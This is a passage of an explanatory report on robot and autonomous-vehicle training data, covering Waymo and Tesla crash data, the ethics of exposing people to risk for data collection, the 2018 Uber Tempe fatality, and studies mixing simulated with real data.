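Remote driving also makes crash reports harder to interpret. Motorhead found five robotaxi crashes in which a Tesla employee was driving the car remotely, in four cases because it had stopped or couldn't proceed. Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all five. Anyone who used these reports as training labels would blame the policy for a person's steering and, in four cases, miss the policy's actual failure, which was getting stuck. More than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, describe no such crash.

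Finally, the outcomes would have to be comparable, but Waymo reports injuries per mile on city streets, while Tesla reports air-bag crashes per mile on all roads with a driver watching. According to Motorhead, city driving rose from 36% to 42% of FSD miles in about a year. City streets are harder than highways, so Tesla's overall crash rate could rise even if the software had improved on both kinds of road.

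A proper experiment would take place inside one company. It would train two policies for the same car, one with more simulated data and one with more real data, and assign them to trips at random. If they have $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ injury crashes per million miles, each would need to drive roughly

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}{(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)^2}$$

million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Starting from Waymo's rate of 0.67, detecting a policy with half as many injury crashes would take 70 million miles for each policy. Detecting a 20% improvement would take more than 500 million each, which is far more than Waymo has ever driven. So even a perfect experiment could use injuries to find only large differences between data strategies.

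### Why did simulation not prevent the construction-zone failures?

The freeway ban came after Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". A widely shared video also showed a Waymo trying to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. The ban marked the second time in 2026 that safety problems had led the company to pause freeway rides.

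None of this would appear in the crash statistics. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted, according to a November 2026 article in Fortune, and the published comparison excludes freeways. A company could therefore halve its crash rate even if its cars kept driving past road workers in a closed lane.

Construction zones are much more common than tornadoes. Waymo's cars must pass many of them every week, and its engineers can add cones and barriers to a simulated road. The engineers may never have simulated the particular closures that caused trouble, but there are several other possible explanations, and each would need a different check.

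| Possible cause | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The training data contained no similar closures | Search the data from before the incident for closures with the same layout |
| The simulated closures were unrealistic | Give the same software the real recording and a simulated copy, and compare its actions |
| The software trusted an outdated map over the cones | Rerun the recording with the lane marked as closed on the map |
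| The software detected the closure but entered anyway | Examine which objects it detected and how it scored each path |
| Remote staff gave bad advice | Examine the record of the remote session |

If the first check finds no similar closures, developers still can't be sure that their absence caused the failure. They could train three versions of the software: the original, one with added closures, and one with the same amount of other freeway data added. Then they could test all three on closures that none of them had trained on. If only the second version improved, that would be strong evidence that data on closures can fix the problem. The third version tests whether any extra freeway data would have brought the same improvement.

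The incidents continued after Waymo had a real recording of the first one and the means to generate thousands of variations. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, but it is weak because a new version takes time to train and check, and the next closure may have looked quite different. Only Waymo has the logs that would settle the question.

Tesla's approach hasn't made construction zones easy either. The senators' letter cites former Tesla video labellers who told Reuters they had seen a car fail to avoid one, and who also described near misses with children. These anecdotes don't show which company has the bigger problem, but large amounts of real driving clearly didn't eliminate Tesla's.

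EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that Waymo will keep testing on freeways with trained specialists. This suggests that Waymo still wants real-world miles before it resumes commercial freeway rides, even though it has one of the most advanced driving simulators.

### What carries over to homes and factories

The safest inference is that each company needs the source of data the other favours. Waymo simulates billions of miles even though it has more driverless experience than any other American company, and Tesla built a simulator despite having one of the world's largest collections of real driving data. Neither company's practice supports a robot maker's plan to use only one source.

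Waymo's record also proves that a machine trained heavily in simulation can be much safer than the average person at a difficult task among the public, but it doesn't prove that simulation is the reason. Robot makers can't use it to decide what share of their training data to simulate. Tesla's record doesn't prove that customers' data are a poor source for learning safety either, since its driverless service is too new to judge.

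Some of Tesla's advantages won't transfer to a home robot. Everyone who drives a Tesla demonstrates driving with the same car and controls that the software uses. A parent who carries a pot across the kitchen produces no data on robot movements, and a home robot has no driver's seat from which the family could take over. Its maker would have to pay remote operators to provide the demonstrations and takeovers that Tesla gets from its customers. The robot could still use something like shadow mode, for example by silently predicting where the child will go next and saving the cases it got wrong.

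Factory robots are more like Waymo's cars than Tesla's. They work in a limited area that engineers can map, and the owner can add sensors and restrict where people walk. But factory maps can go out of date, just as road maps do in construction zones. A robot that relies only on its map might drive into an aisle that workers have taped off for repairs.

Sensors matter in both settings. A camera can't reliably distinguish a pot of water at 20°C from one at 85°C, however many videos the policy has trained on. The infrared sensor suggested earlier could, and it might prevent more scalds than training on another million simulated spills. Before concluding that a robot needs more data, its developers should check whether its sensors can detect the hazard.

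Robot makers can also run the experiment that Waymo and Tesla haven't provided, and counting near misses would make it much faster. Suppose a child comes dangerously close to a moving robot once per 1,000 robot-hours under one policy and half as often under another. By the formula above, detecting the difference would take about 47,000 robot-hours per policy. A fleet of 1,000 robots, split evenly and working eight hours a day, would finish in 12 days. If the makers counted only events that occur once per 100,000 robot-hours, the same comparison would take more than three years.

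## When is it acceptable to expose bystanders and workers to risk for data?

A robot maker that compared two policies by counting near misses, as just suggested, would record about 70 times when a child came dangerously close to a moving robot. Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on why the children were in danger.

### Three ways to record a danger

Developers can create a danger in order to record it, let a danger they discover continue so that they get more recordings, or record the near misses that arise while a robot does work that people want done anyway. One way to tell these apart is to ask whether the developers would run the robot the same way if they weren't recording.

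| Kind of exposure | Example with the pot of hot water | Same behaviour with the recorder off? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging a danger | Developers ask a parent to let the child run at the robot | No | Only with a mannequin, or with informed adults whom it can't seriously injure |
| Letting a known danger continue | Logs show that the robot passes too close to children, and developers delay the fix until they have 500 clips | No | Not if it could seriously hurt someone |
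| Recording ordinary use | A family uses the robot in its kitchen, and the robot saves near misses | Yes | Yes, if the robot would be safe enough to use without any recording |

Robotics has a respectable history of staging risky situations to collect data. The international limits on how hard a robot may press against a worker rest partly on a University of Mainz study in which 100 adult volunteers let a machine press on 29 points of the body until the pressure began to hurt. Nobody could justify a similar study that exposed toddlers to hot water.

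Developers can more easily slip into letting a known danger continue, because they only have to do nothing. A notorious example from medicine is the Tuskegee study. From 1932 to 1972, US government doctors observed Black men with untreated syphilis, although penicillin had been available as a cure since the 1940s. A robot maker would do something similar on a small scale if it told remote operators to wait an extra second before taking over, to see what the robot did next. That would be a good experiment with a mannequin but wrong with a child. Sinha and colleagues warn that a poorly designed collection process can reward volume over quality. An operator who earned a bonus for each recorded near miss would also have a reason to take over late.

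Recording ordinary use is the easiest to defend, but a company can apply the term too broadly. If it sells an unfinished robot at a discount because it needs the recordings, the family that buys it is taking part in an experiment, even if the contract calls it something else.

### What future benefits can justify

The main argument for exposure is that it could prevent many more injuries than it causes. Suppose 100,000 home robots work eight hours a day, a child steps into the path of the hot water once per 100,000 robot-hours, and one in ten of these encounters ends in a scald. That makes about 292 scalds a year. Suppose also that a year's trial with 1,000 robots would improve the policy enough to halve that number. The trial would cause about three scalds and then prevent 146 every year.

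This calculation compares the trial with having no data at all, when developers should compare it with the best substitute. If real exposure would prevent $P_{\text{real}}$ injuries a year, the substitute would prevent $P_{\text{sub}}$, and the exposure itself causes $C$ more injuries than the substitute, then after $t$ years

$$\text{net injuries prevented} = (P_{\text{real}} - P_{\text{sub}})\,t - C.$$

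The same 1,000 robots could carry lukewarm water. Real children would still run around them and the water would still spill, but it wouldn't scald anyone. The cameras would record less steam, so suppose the resulting policy prevented 145 scalds a year instead of 146. The policy trained with hot water would then take three years to make up for the three children scalded while collecting its data. Staged trials with hot water and a mannequin could probably supply the missing footage of steam anyway.

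A second argument is that some hazards can't be simulated. Nobody can simulate how toddlers move, which is a good reason to record robots around real children. But those recordings don't require hot water, because the toddlers' movements can be captured without the risk of burns. The argument is stronger when the danger can't be separated from what developers need to measure. When a robot lifts a frail person out of bed, the danger lies in the load on that person's body, and a mannequin can't report pain. Developers could start with healthy volunteers, but they would eventually have to try the robot with a frail patient.

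Refusing all real exposure also puts people at risk, because the first toddler to pull on the arm of a robot trained only in simulation would be a customer's child, with no engineer watching. Sinha and colleagues warn that collecting representative safety data may put people in harm's way, and they call the implications of this tradeoff "largely underexplored". They suggest using text, images and videos of people as one way to reduce the harm.

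The first encounters between robots and toddlers will happen somewhere, and it is better if they are supervised, with the most dangerous part removed. That still leaves open who has to agree to them.

### Does everyone at risk have to consent?

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the idea that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others. If that right were absolute, nobody could drive a car. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (Van de Poel, 2015) cites Hansson for a related problem. If a new technology needed the consent of everyone it might affect, any one of them could veto it, however large the benefits to everyone else. Hansson argues that exposure is acceptable when it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but nearly everyone gains from having roads.

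Exposing the family that owns the robot to risk can be acceptable because the family also gets the robot's help. A visiting child bears the same risk but benefits much less.

Letting any one person veto the risk is also less of a problem in a home than on a road. A car company can't ask everyone who might cross the street, but a robot maker can ask every adult in a household and, if one refuses, go ahead in other homes. The child is a harder case because the parents, who would normally decide for a toddler, also want the robot to carry dinner to the table. Their permission therefore protects the child less than it seems to.

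Consent also requires information that may not exist. Van de Poel points out that researchers in medical trials usually know the possible effects, if not their probabilities, while a new technology may cause harms that nobody has thought of. He therefore replaces individual consent with several conditions. The people affected must be informed and able to influence the experiment and withdraw from it, and a democratically legitimate body must approve it. To stop a majority from sacrificing a few people, he adds that vulnerable people must be excluded, given extra protection or particularly benefit from the experiment, and that hazards and benefits must be shared fairly.

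### Why research rules rarely reach products

These conditions are among 16 that van de Poel adapted from three sets of rules for research on people. The Nuremberg Code, written after the Nazi experiments, requires consent and forbids experiments when there is another way to get the knowledge. The Declaration of Helsinki, which governs medical research, requires treatment and compensation for people who are harmed. The Common Rule, a US regulation, lists what review boards must check before they approve a study, including whether it minimises risks and selects its subjects fairly.

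A robot maker can usually avoid all three. The Common Rule mainly binds research that the US government conducts or pays for, and it defines research as work designed to produce generalizable knowledge. A company that uses its own money to improve its own product can fall outside the rule on both counts. A university that filmed toddlers around the same robot would normally need a review board's approval first.

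Habit also influences which risks people accept. A Philosophical Disquisitions blog post (2016) on van de Poel's article contrasts the iPhone, which Apple could just start selling, with a new cancer drug, which would have needed a decade of trials. The textbook chapter *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* argues that if strict controls are right for medical experiments, they are also right for experimental technology, which can affect people just as much. That seems correct for a robot that carries boiling water, but a decade of trials would be excessive for one that folds towels.

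### What went wrong in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving software, and an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

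The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and it discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed. It therefore did not predict that she was crossing into the car's lane until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

Even then, the software didn't brake hard. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. By the end of that second, braking could no longer prevent the crash, and the software was designed not to brake hard if that would only make the crash less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber had relied on Vasquez to handle the emergency but hadn't programmed an alert to tell her it had begun.

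The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies said the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes couldn't prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's system on, so the conflict was fixable.

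The remaining safeguard was the human operator, Vasquez. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Uber had weakened this safeguard too. In autumn 2017 it went from two operators per car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Attention fades during long, uneventful supervision, and the company had evidence of this. Managers seldom checked the video recordings of operators, but they had still caught 18 people breaking the phone ban in less than a year. The division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department or dedicated safety manager.

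Uber's car was on the road only for testing and data, not ordinary use, because the company had stopped carrying passengers in November 2017 to concentrate on development. Its testing was closest to letting a known danger continue, rather than staging one, because operators routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks and the software was not designed to expect people to cross there.

Tests with simulated pedestrians crossing as Herzberg did could probably have exposed the flaw before the car endangered a real person. When Uber reran the crash in simulation with its software from six months later, the car began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided her. The risk was also unfair to Herzberg, who had no home address, according to the local fire department, and was unlikely to be an early customer for robotaxis.

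### Who took the blame

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

The legal consequences fell more heavily on Vasquez, the backup driver, than on Uber. Uber quickly settled with the family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, and in 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. By then Uber had agreed to sell its self-driving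 division to another self-driving company for $4 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had limited control over it, and so protects the system. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Newspapers blamed operators who had shut off pumps supplying cooling water. But no instrument in the control room directly showed the water level in the steam generator, and the reading the operators used instead was misleading. Managers had also left a recurring filter fault unrepaired.

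The idea only partly fits the Tempe crash. Vasquez chose to stream the show, and paying attention would probably have prevented the crash. But Uber could have predicted that some operator would look away, and it decided how much safety would depend on the operator.

The person nearest the home robot might be a remote operator watching four robots, or a parent in the next room. If the robot scalds a child, the maker could argue that the operator should have taken over or that the parent should have kept the child out of the kitchen. It would be fairer to settle responsibility before a trial starts, by writing down which dangers each person must catch and testing whether people can catch them. If operators miss one staged danger in ten, the maker knows that some real ones will get through, and it should answer for those.

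### Workers, and people who happen to be nearby

The first people killed by robots were workers. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts how a robotic vehicle crushed Robert Williams, aged 25, at a Ford plant in Michigan in 1979, while he was fetching parts by hand because the inventory system had a fault. Factories came to rely on fences that cut a robot's power when someone opens them, but a fence doesn't protect workers whose job gives them a reason to cross it. In 1981, Kenji Urada, a Japanese maintenance worker, climbed over such a fence instead of opening it, and died.

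Learning robots increasingly have to work close to people. Most humanoids still operate in confined industrial spaces such as car factories and warehouses, Digital Journal reports, so for now they mainly endanger workers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) calls a new model designed for close contact an industry milestone.

Plaintiffs in several recent lawsuits allege the injuries or near misses described below. None of the reports on these lawsuits describes a court ruling on the allegations.

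Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims it fired him days after he warned executives about its robots. Futurism reports that one robot allegedly malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025) summarizes the complaint, which also alleges that Figure had no formal system for tracking near misses and removed a safety feature for aesthetic reasons. Figure denies the claims and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, according to The Rundown Robotics.

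If Gruendel is right about the tracking, the employee faced the danger and the company had no reliable way to learn from it. When staff take risks to test robots, the company should at least be able to learn from the results. Staff agree to this work and are paid for it, but their consent means little if they can lose their jobs for objecting.

Peter Hinterdobler, a robotics technician at Tesla, is suing Tesla and the robot maker Fanuc for $51 million. He says an industrial arm struck him without warning and knocked him unconscious in July 2023 while he was helping to take it apart. Manufacturing Dive reports that he puts his medical expenses so far at about $1 million. Records of robot-related deaths show that maintenance has long been dangerous, but a dataset of robots doing their normal jobs would miss this danger.

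People who don't work with robots have complaints too. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) describes a lawsuit by a parking attendant who says a Starship Technologies delivery robot knocked her down at work in Tempe in autumn 2023. *Lawsuit says Arizona University Employee Struck, Hurt by Food Delivery Robot* (2026) cites a police report that gives her age as 73. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) also mentions a New Jersey cyclist who says a robot hit him and who plans to sue. Neither had a say in putting the robots there. By Hansson's standard, their claim to protection is stronger than that of a customer or a trained technician.

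### Conditions for a trial in real homes

Developers should start with substitutes for people and increase exposure one step at a time. They can begin with simulation and generated scenes like those in RoboShackles, then use mannequins, then adult volunteers with lukewarm water, and only then families. Before each new step, they should write down which question they couldn't answer with the previous one.

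The first family trial should be small. Van de Poel recommends scaling up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more. A maker might start with 100 robots that carry only lukewarm liquids and that slow down whenever a child is in the room.

It should also fix its stopping rules in advance, because a team with a launch date will be tempted to explain each incident away. Any injury to a child should stop the trial immediately. Near misses need a threshold. Suppose the maker predicts one spill near a child per 10,000 robot-hours and plans a trial of 20,000 hours, which 100 robots would complete in 25 days. It then expects $\mu = 2$ spills, and the chance of $k$ or more is

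$$P(X \geq k) = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^i}{i!}.$$

If the prediction is right, the chance of six or more spills is 1.7%, so a sixth spill would be strong evidence that the prediction was wrong, and the trial should stop. The rule isn't very sensitive. If spills were really four times as common as predicted, the trial would still have a 19% chance of finishing with fewer than six. A lower threshold would catch more bad policies, but it would also stop more good ones.

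Someone outside the company should review the plan and have the power to end the trial. At Uber, the head of operations also had the duties of a safety manager, and Arizona didn't require an application for testing. The NTSB recommended that the state require an application that includes a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and that a group of experts evaluate the application before granting a permit. A panel for home robots could work the same way if it receives the near-miss counts directly and includes members who represent families.

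Families need to know that the robot is being tested, what it records and which accidents the maker considers possible. Babysitters and the parents of visiting children need the same information, in a form short enough to read at the door, and should be able to ask for the robot to stay parked during the visit. The family should be able to leave the trial without paying a penalty.

Finally, the maker should pay for any injury without requiring the victim to prove fault, because the maker holds the logs that would prove it. The parking attendant in Tempe says the robot hit her in 2023, and she was still seeking compensation in July 2026. Money set aside before a trial could cover an injured person's medical bills within weeks, while investigators work out what went wrong.

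## Should simulation or real data come first, and does mixing them work better?

A home trial with safeguards like these produces real data slowly, so developers have to decide what to train on in the meantime. Robots are usually better at completing tasks when trained on a mixture of simulated and real data than on real data alone, even when most of the mixture is simulated. The main experiments on mixing measure task completion rather than harm, so it is still an open question whether mixing also makes robots safer.

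### The case for real data first

Sergey Levine, a roboticist who co-founded Physical Intelligence, argued for real data in his 2025 essay "Sporks of AGI". A spork tries to be both a spoon and a fork and does neither job well. Levine thinks the same of substitutes for real robot experience, such as simulation and videos of people. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Somebody has to design the link between the substitute and the real robot, for example by writing the simulator's physics, and the designer's assumptions limit what the robot can learn.
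2. Only behaviour that works in both settings, and that the model doesn't treat as belonging to just one of them, will transfer.
3. More powerful models are better at telling the two settings apart, so less behaviour transfers as models improve.
4. Developers can hide the differences from the model, but this makes it worse at generalising.
5. Substitutes should therefore supplement real data, not replace it.

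In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Levine said that synthetic experience lets a system rehearse and compare alternatives but can't teach it anything new about the world. He expects models to get more out of simulation once they have learned from a lot of real data, as language models did with synthetic text. He also told Heater (2026), in *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*, that real data is easier to get than many researchers assume.

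One reader objected that the essay's thesis is a tautology, since real data is obviously the best to train on, and that what matters is how much of it a robot needs. A tennis player can build most of their skill through drills before facing strong opponents.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley and co-founder of Ambi Robotics, describes the shortage in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025). He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of data. AIRoA MoMa's raw recordings have since reached about nine years, which leaves the gap almost unchanged.

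Goldberg accepts that simulation works well for flying and walking, but calls it unreliable for handling objects. Friction and small deformations are hard to model, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. He would instead combine learning with conventional engineering, such as motion planning, to make robots reliable enough for paid work, then use the data they record for training. Ambi's package-sorting robots collected 22 years of data in four years this way.

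### The case for simulation first

*Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at NVIDIA and several universities, makes a moderate case for simulation. (Goldberg is a co-author, so the two sides overlap.) They argue that real demonstrations are slow and expensive to collect, and that nobody knows whether more of them would be enough to produce a general-purpose robot. Software can turn a few dozen simulated demonstrations into thousands by adapting them to new object positions. The simulator doesn't have to match reality closely if training also includes some real data, and its variety can prepare the robot for situations missing from the real data.

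Ranjay Krishna of the Allen Institute for AI told the newsletter Understanding AI in 2026 that enough variety in simulation can overcome the gap between simulation and reality. Krishna's group generated 5,704 hours of simulated robot movements in 94,200 environments, and the resulting policy completed several tasks with rigid objects on a real robot. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, points out that learning from working robots is hard to start because nobody will deploy a robot until it is useful, and making it useful takes data. Goldberg's answer is to use conventional engineering, but that is easier to apply to sorting packages than to helping in a kitchen.

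Most of the experts the newsletter interviewed were less optimistic about simulation. Krishna's group also left out fluids, cloth and tight insertions, where simulators are weakest.

The roboticist Eric Jang made a separate argument about testing, predicting in an evjang blog post (2021) that general-purpose robots would be so hard to evaluate in real life that developers would have to rely more on simulation.

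### Which claims carry over to safety?

Nearly all of these arguments are about making robots more skilful. Some apply equally well to safety, but others depend on failures being harmless.

| Claim | Does it carry over to safety? |
|---|---|
| Simulation can't teach a robot anything new about the world | Yes. Simulated children can't show how often real children run at a robot |
| Simulation lets a robot rehearse and compare alternatives | Yes. Nobody should put a child at risk twice to compare two ways of braking |
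| Robots can learn from their failures at work | Only where those failures are harmless, or where the hazard would arise anyway |
| Small physical errors make simulated handling unreliable | Yes for spills and slipping grips, less so for keeping a distance |
| Variety makes up for imperfect simulation | Only for hazards that the simulator contains |
| General-purpose robots need simulated testing | Yes, especially for rare hazards |

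Ambi's robots drop a package a few times an hour. At three an hour, 22 years of work would include more than half a million drops, plenty to learn from. Levine similarly looks for jobs that a robot does fairly well but sometimes gets wrong, like making coffee in the company's office. A robot carrying hot water past a child can't learn from repeated spills, because any one of them could burn the child.

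*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) attributes slow progress on the safety of vision-language-action (VLA) models partly to a shortage of recorded failures and near misses involving contact. Working robots will produce such data slowly for the most serious hazards, which is the strongest reason to simulate those hazards.

### What happens when developers vary the mixture?

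The usual method draws each training example from the simulated data with probability $\alpha$ and from the real data otherwise, which gives the loss

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{sim}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{real}}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 1, the policy learns only from simulation. *HyperSim* (2026) recommends a value just below 1. Simulation's share of the training examples can differ from its share of the collected data, because training can repeat a small real dataset many times.

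Three more studies from 2026 tested mixtures of simulated and real data on physical robots: *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (Lei, Liu and colleagues), *Getting Out and Getting Back* (Liu, Kim and colleagues) and *Zero-HLM*. The table gives average success rates, with a dash where a comparison is missing.

| Study | Tasks | Real demonstrations | Simulated demonstrations | Real only | Mixed |
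|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maddukuri and colleagues | Six, including moving a cup and closing a cabinet | 20 or 50 per task | 1,000 or 10,000 per task, plus data from other tasks | 45% | 83% |
| Lei and colleagues | Three, including hanging up a mug | 50 per task | About 3,000 per task | 28% | 51% |
| Liu and colleagues | Sorting objects from a moving belt | 100 | About 1,500 | 52% | 86% |
| *Zero-HLM* | Three humanoid tasks | 100 per task | 800 per task | — | 53% |

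The gains are large, but some of the averages make them look larger than is typical. In Maddukuri and colleagues' study, success at closing the cabinet rose from 10% to 100%. Without that task, the average gain falls from 38 percentage points to 27. The 51% for Lei and colleagues uses the best of three mixing ratios for each task, and the average over all three ratios is 39%.

Simulation helped most where real data were scarce. When Maddukuri and colleagues tested a humanoid on unfamiliar objects, it succeeded 10% of the time with real data alone and 80% with a mix of real and simulated data. This is encouraging for rare hazards, which are also missing from real data. But the team warns that liquids remain hard to simulate, and its pouring task used a ping-pong ball instead of liquid.

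One way more simulated data can stop helping is by making real data too small a share of training. With 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations of moving a cup, Maddukuri and colleagues got their best success rate, 95%, when 99% of the training examples were simulated. Success dropped to as low as 60% at shares of 99.5% and 99.9%. At 99.9%, about one in a thousand training examples is real, compared with ten at 99%. An even split also did worse than 99%, perhaps because it repeats each real demonstration 50 times as often as each simulated one.

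No single ratio of simulated to real data works everywhere. In tests where a second simulator stood in for the real world, Lei and colleagues got the best results when 1.6% to 30% of the examples came from that second simulator.

The other limit, according to *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (Wei, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), is that gains from adding simulated data eventually level off, though adding real data raises the level they reach. Where they level off depends on the policy. In *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), using five simulated examples per real one instead of one raised the XR-1 policy's success rate from 50% to 70% on one hard task, while the ACT policy stayed at zero on two tasks at every ratio.

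Mixing simulated and real data doesn't always work better. On one task in *Zero-HLM*, training on 800 simulated demonstrations alone beat training on a mix of simulated demonstrations and 100 real ones. Its developers suspect that the remaining visual differences between simulation and reality caused this.

### Should a policy know what is simulated?

These experiments also test the third step of Levine's argument, that models will transfer less from simulation as they get better at recognising it. Simulated data still helped Lei and colleagues' policies, even though a small classifier trained on the policies' internal features could tell simulated from real scenes almost every time. Wei and colleagues likewise found that their best policies distinguished the two, and that some visual difference between them improved performance.

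Transfer seems to require the two settings to be similar but still distinguishable. When Lei and colleagues pushed the features for the two settings further apart, average success fell from 52% to 47%. But when the settings looked alike and differed only in their physics, policies did worse on two of three tasks than when the settings also looked different. A simulated pot of water that looks real but sloshes too little could therefore be worse than one that looks obviously fake, because the policy has no cue that real water behaves differently.

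Labelling each example as simulated or real, while training the remaining features to be similar, raised success on the physical robot from 51% to 70% at the best ratios. This supports Levine's fourth step, that hiding the difference between simulated and real data is harmful, but it weakens the third. The policies were much smaller than a modern VLA, so larger ones might still behave as Levine predicts. Liu and colleagues' evidence suggests otherwise. A large pre-trained model trained on 100 real and 1,500 simulated demonstrations succeeded 90% of the time, at least matching the same model trained on 1,000 real ones.

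### Turning one near miss into many examples

Mixing also suggests how to use the few near misses that a fleet records. World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) describes a system that turns one physical task into many simulated worlds, and Waymo does something similar for driving. Take the sample record from earlier, in which a hard stop spilled hot water near the child. Developers could learn from it in a loop, though errors can enter at every step:

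1. They reconstruct the event from the robot's log. Errors come from whatever the robot measured badly. The water stood 2 centimetres below the rim. If the reconstruction puts it 3 centimetres below, nothing spills and the abrupt stop looks safe. The first check is whether the simulation reproduces the spill.
2. They vary the child's speed and path, the water level and the robot's route. The variations include only what the developers think of. If every simulated child walks in a straight line, the policy won't be ready for one who turns back.
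3. In each variation, the simulator tries several responses, such as stopping at once, stopping over a full second or turning away, and labels the least harmful. These labels are only as good as the simulated child's reactions.
4. They train the policy on the variations together with real recordings. If only the simulated trips are dangerous, the policy could learn to react to signs of simulation, much as the policy trained on RoboShackles may have reacted to signs of editing. The developers should therefore add harmless simulated trips, and real spills staged with a mannequin and cold water.
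5. They check the simulator and the new policy against later near misses from homes that supplied no training data, and any mismatch sends them back to the first step. Small samples can mislead here. A simulator that predicts 70% of outcomes correctly has a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right.

Liu and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of which errors to fix first. Matching the simulator's images, physics and robot control to reality improved success by 18 percentage points on average, while making the simulated movements more human-like improved it by 10. Many of their comparisons have overlapping margins of error, so this is only a trend. For the pot, it suggests measuring the water and the brakes before trying to make the simulated robot move like a person.

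Their robot also showed why developers should check whether a robot's recoveries are dangerous. After missing an object, it accelerated backwards along the belt to catch it. The researchers think it learned this from simulation, because they had discarded failed real attempts. The recovery counted as a success, but a robot that lunged after a slipping pot could hit the child.

### How to spend the next $100,000

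A developer choosing between sources can compare how much harm the next purchase from each would prevent per dollar:

$$v_i = \frac{\sum_h N_h\, s_h\, \Delta_{i,h} - C_i}{k_i}.$$

Here $N_h$ is the expected number of injuries per year from hazard $h$, $s_h$ is their severity, and $\Delta_{i,h}$ is the share of those injuries that the next batch of data from source $i$ would prevent. $C_i$ is the harm that collecting the batch would add, on the same scale, and $k_i$ is the batch's cost. The developer buys from the source with the highest $v_i$, then recalculates, because each purchase changes the value of the next.

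Suppose 100,000 home robots cause 292 scalds a year, as in the earlier example, and all the scalds are equally severe. Assume also that:

- 200 of the scalds begin when the robot brakes too hard, and 92 when a child pulls on its arm.
- Each $100,000 spent on simulation prevents half of the remaining braking scalds. It prevents no pulling scalds, because no simulated child pulls.
- $100,000 spent on searching fleet logs finds 37 real near misses, at the earlier price of $2,700 each. About 12 involve pulling, and training on them prevents a fifth of the pulling scalds.

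| Next $100,000 | Scalds prevented per year by simulation | Scalds prevented per year by fleet logs |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 18 |
| Second | 50 | 18 |
| Third | 25 | 18 |
| Fourth | 12.5 | 18 |

The developer should buy simulation three times and then search the logs. After that, simulation becomes the better purchase again, because the 12 recordings show how children pull on the arm and the developer can add pulling to the simulator. If the next $100,000 of simulation halves the remaining 74 pulling scalds, it prevents 37 a year. This is one way real data could raise the plateau that Wei and colleagues found.

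If the simulator models sloshing so badly that training in it prevents only 5% of the braking scalds, sparing 10 people a year, the logs are the better first purchase.

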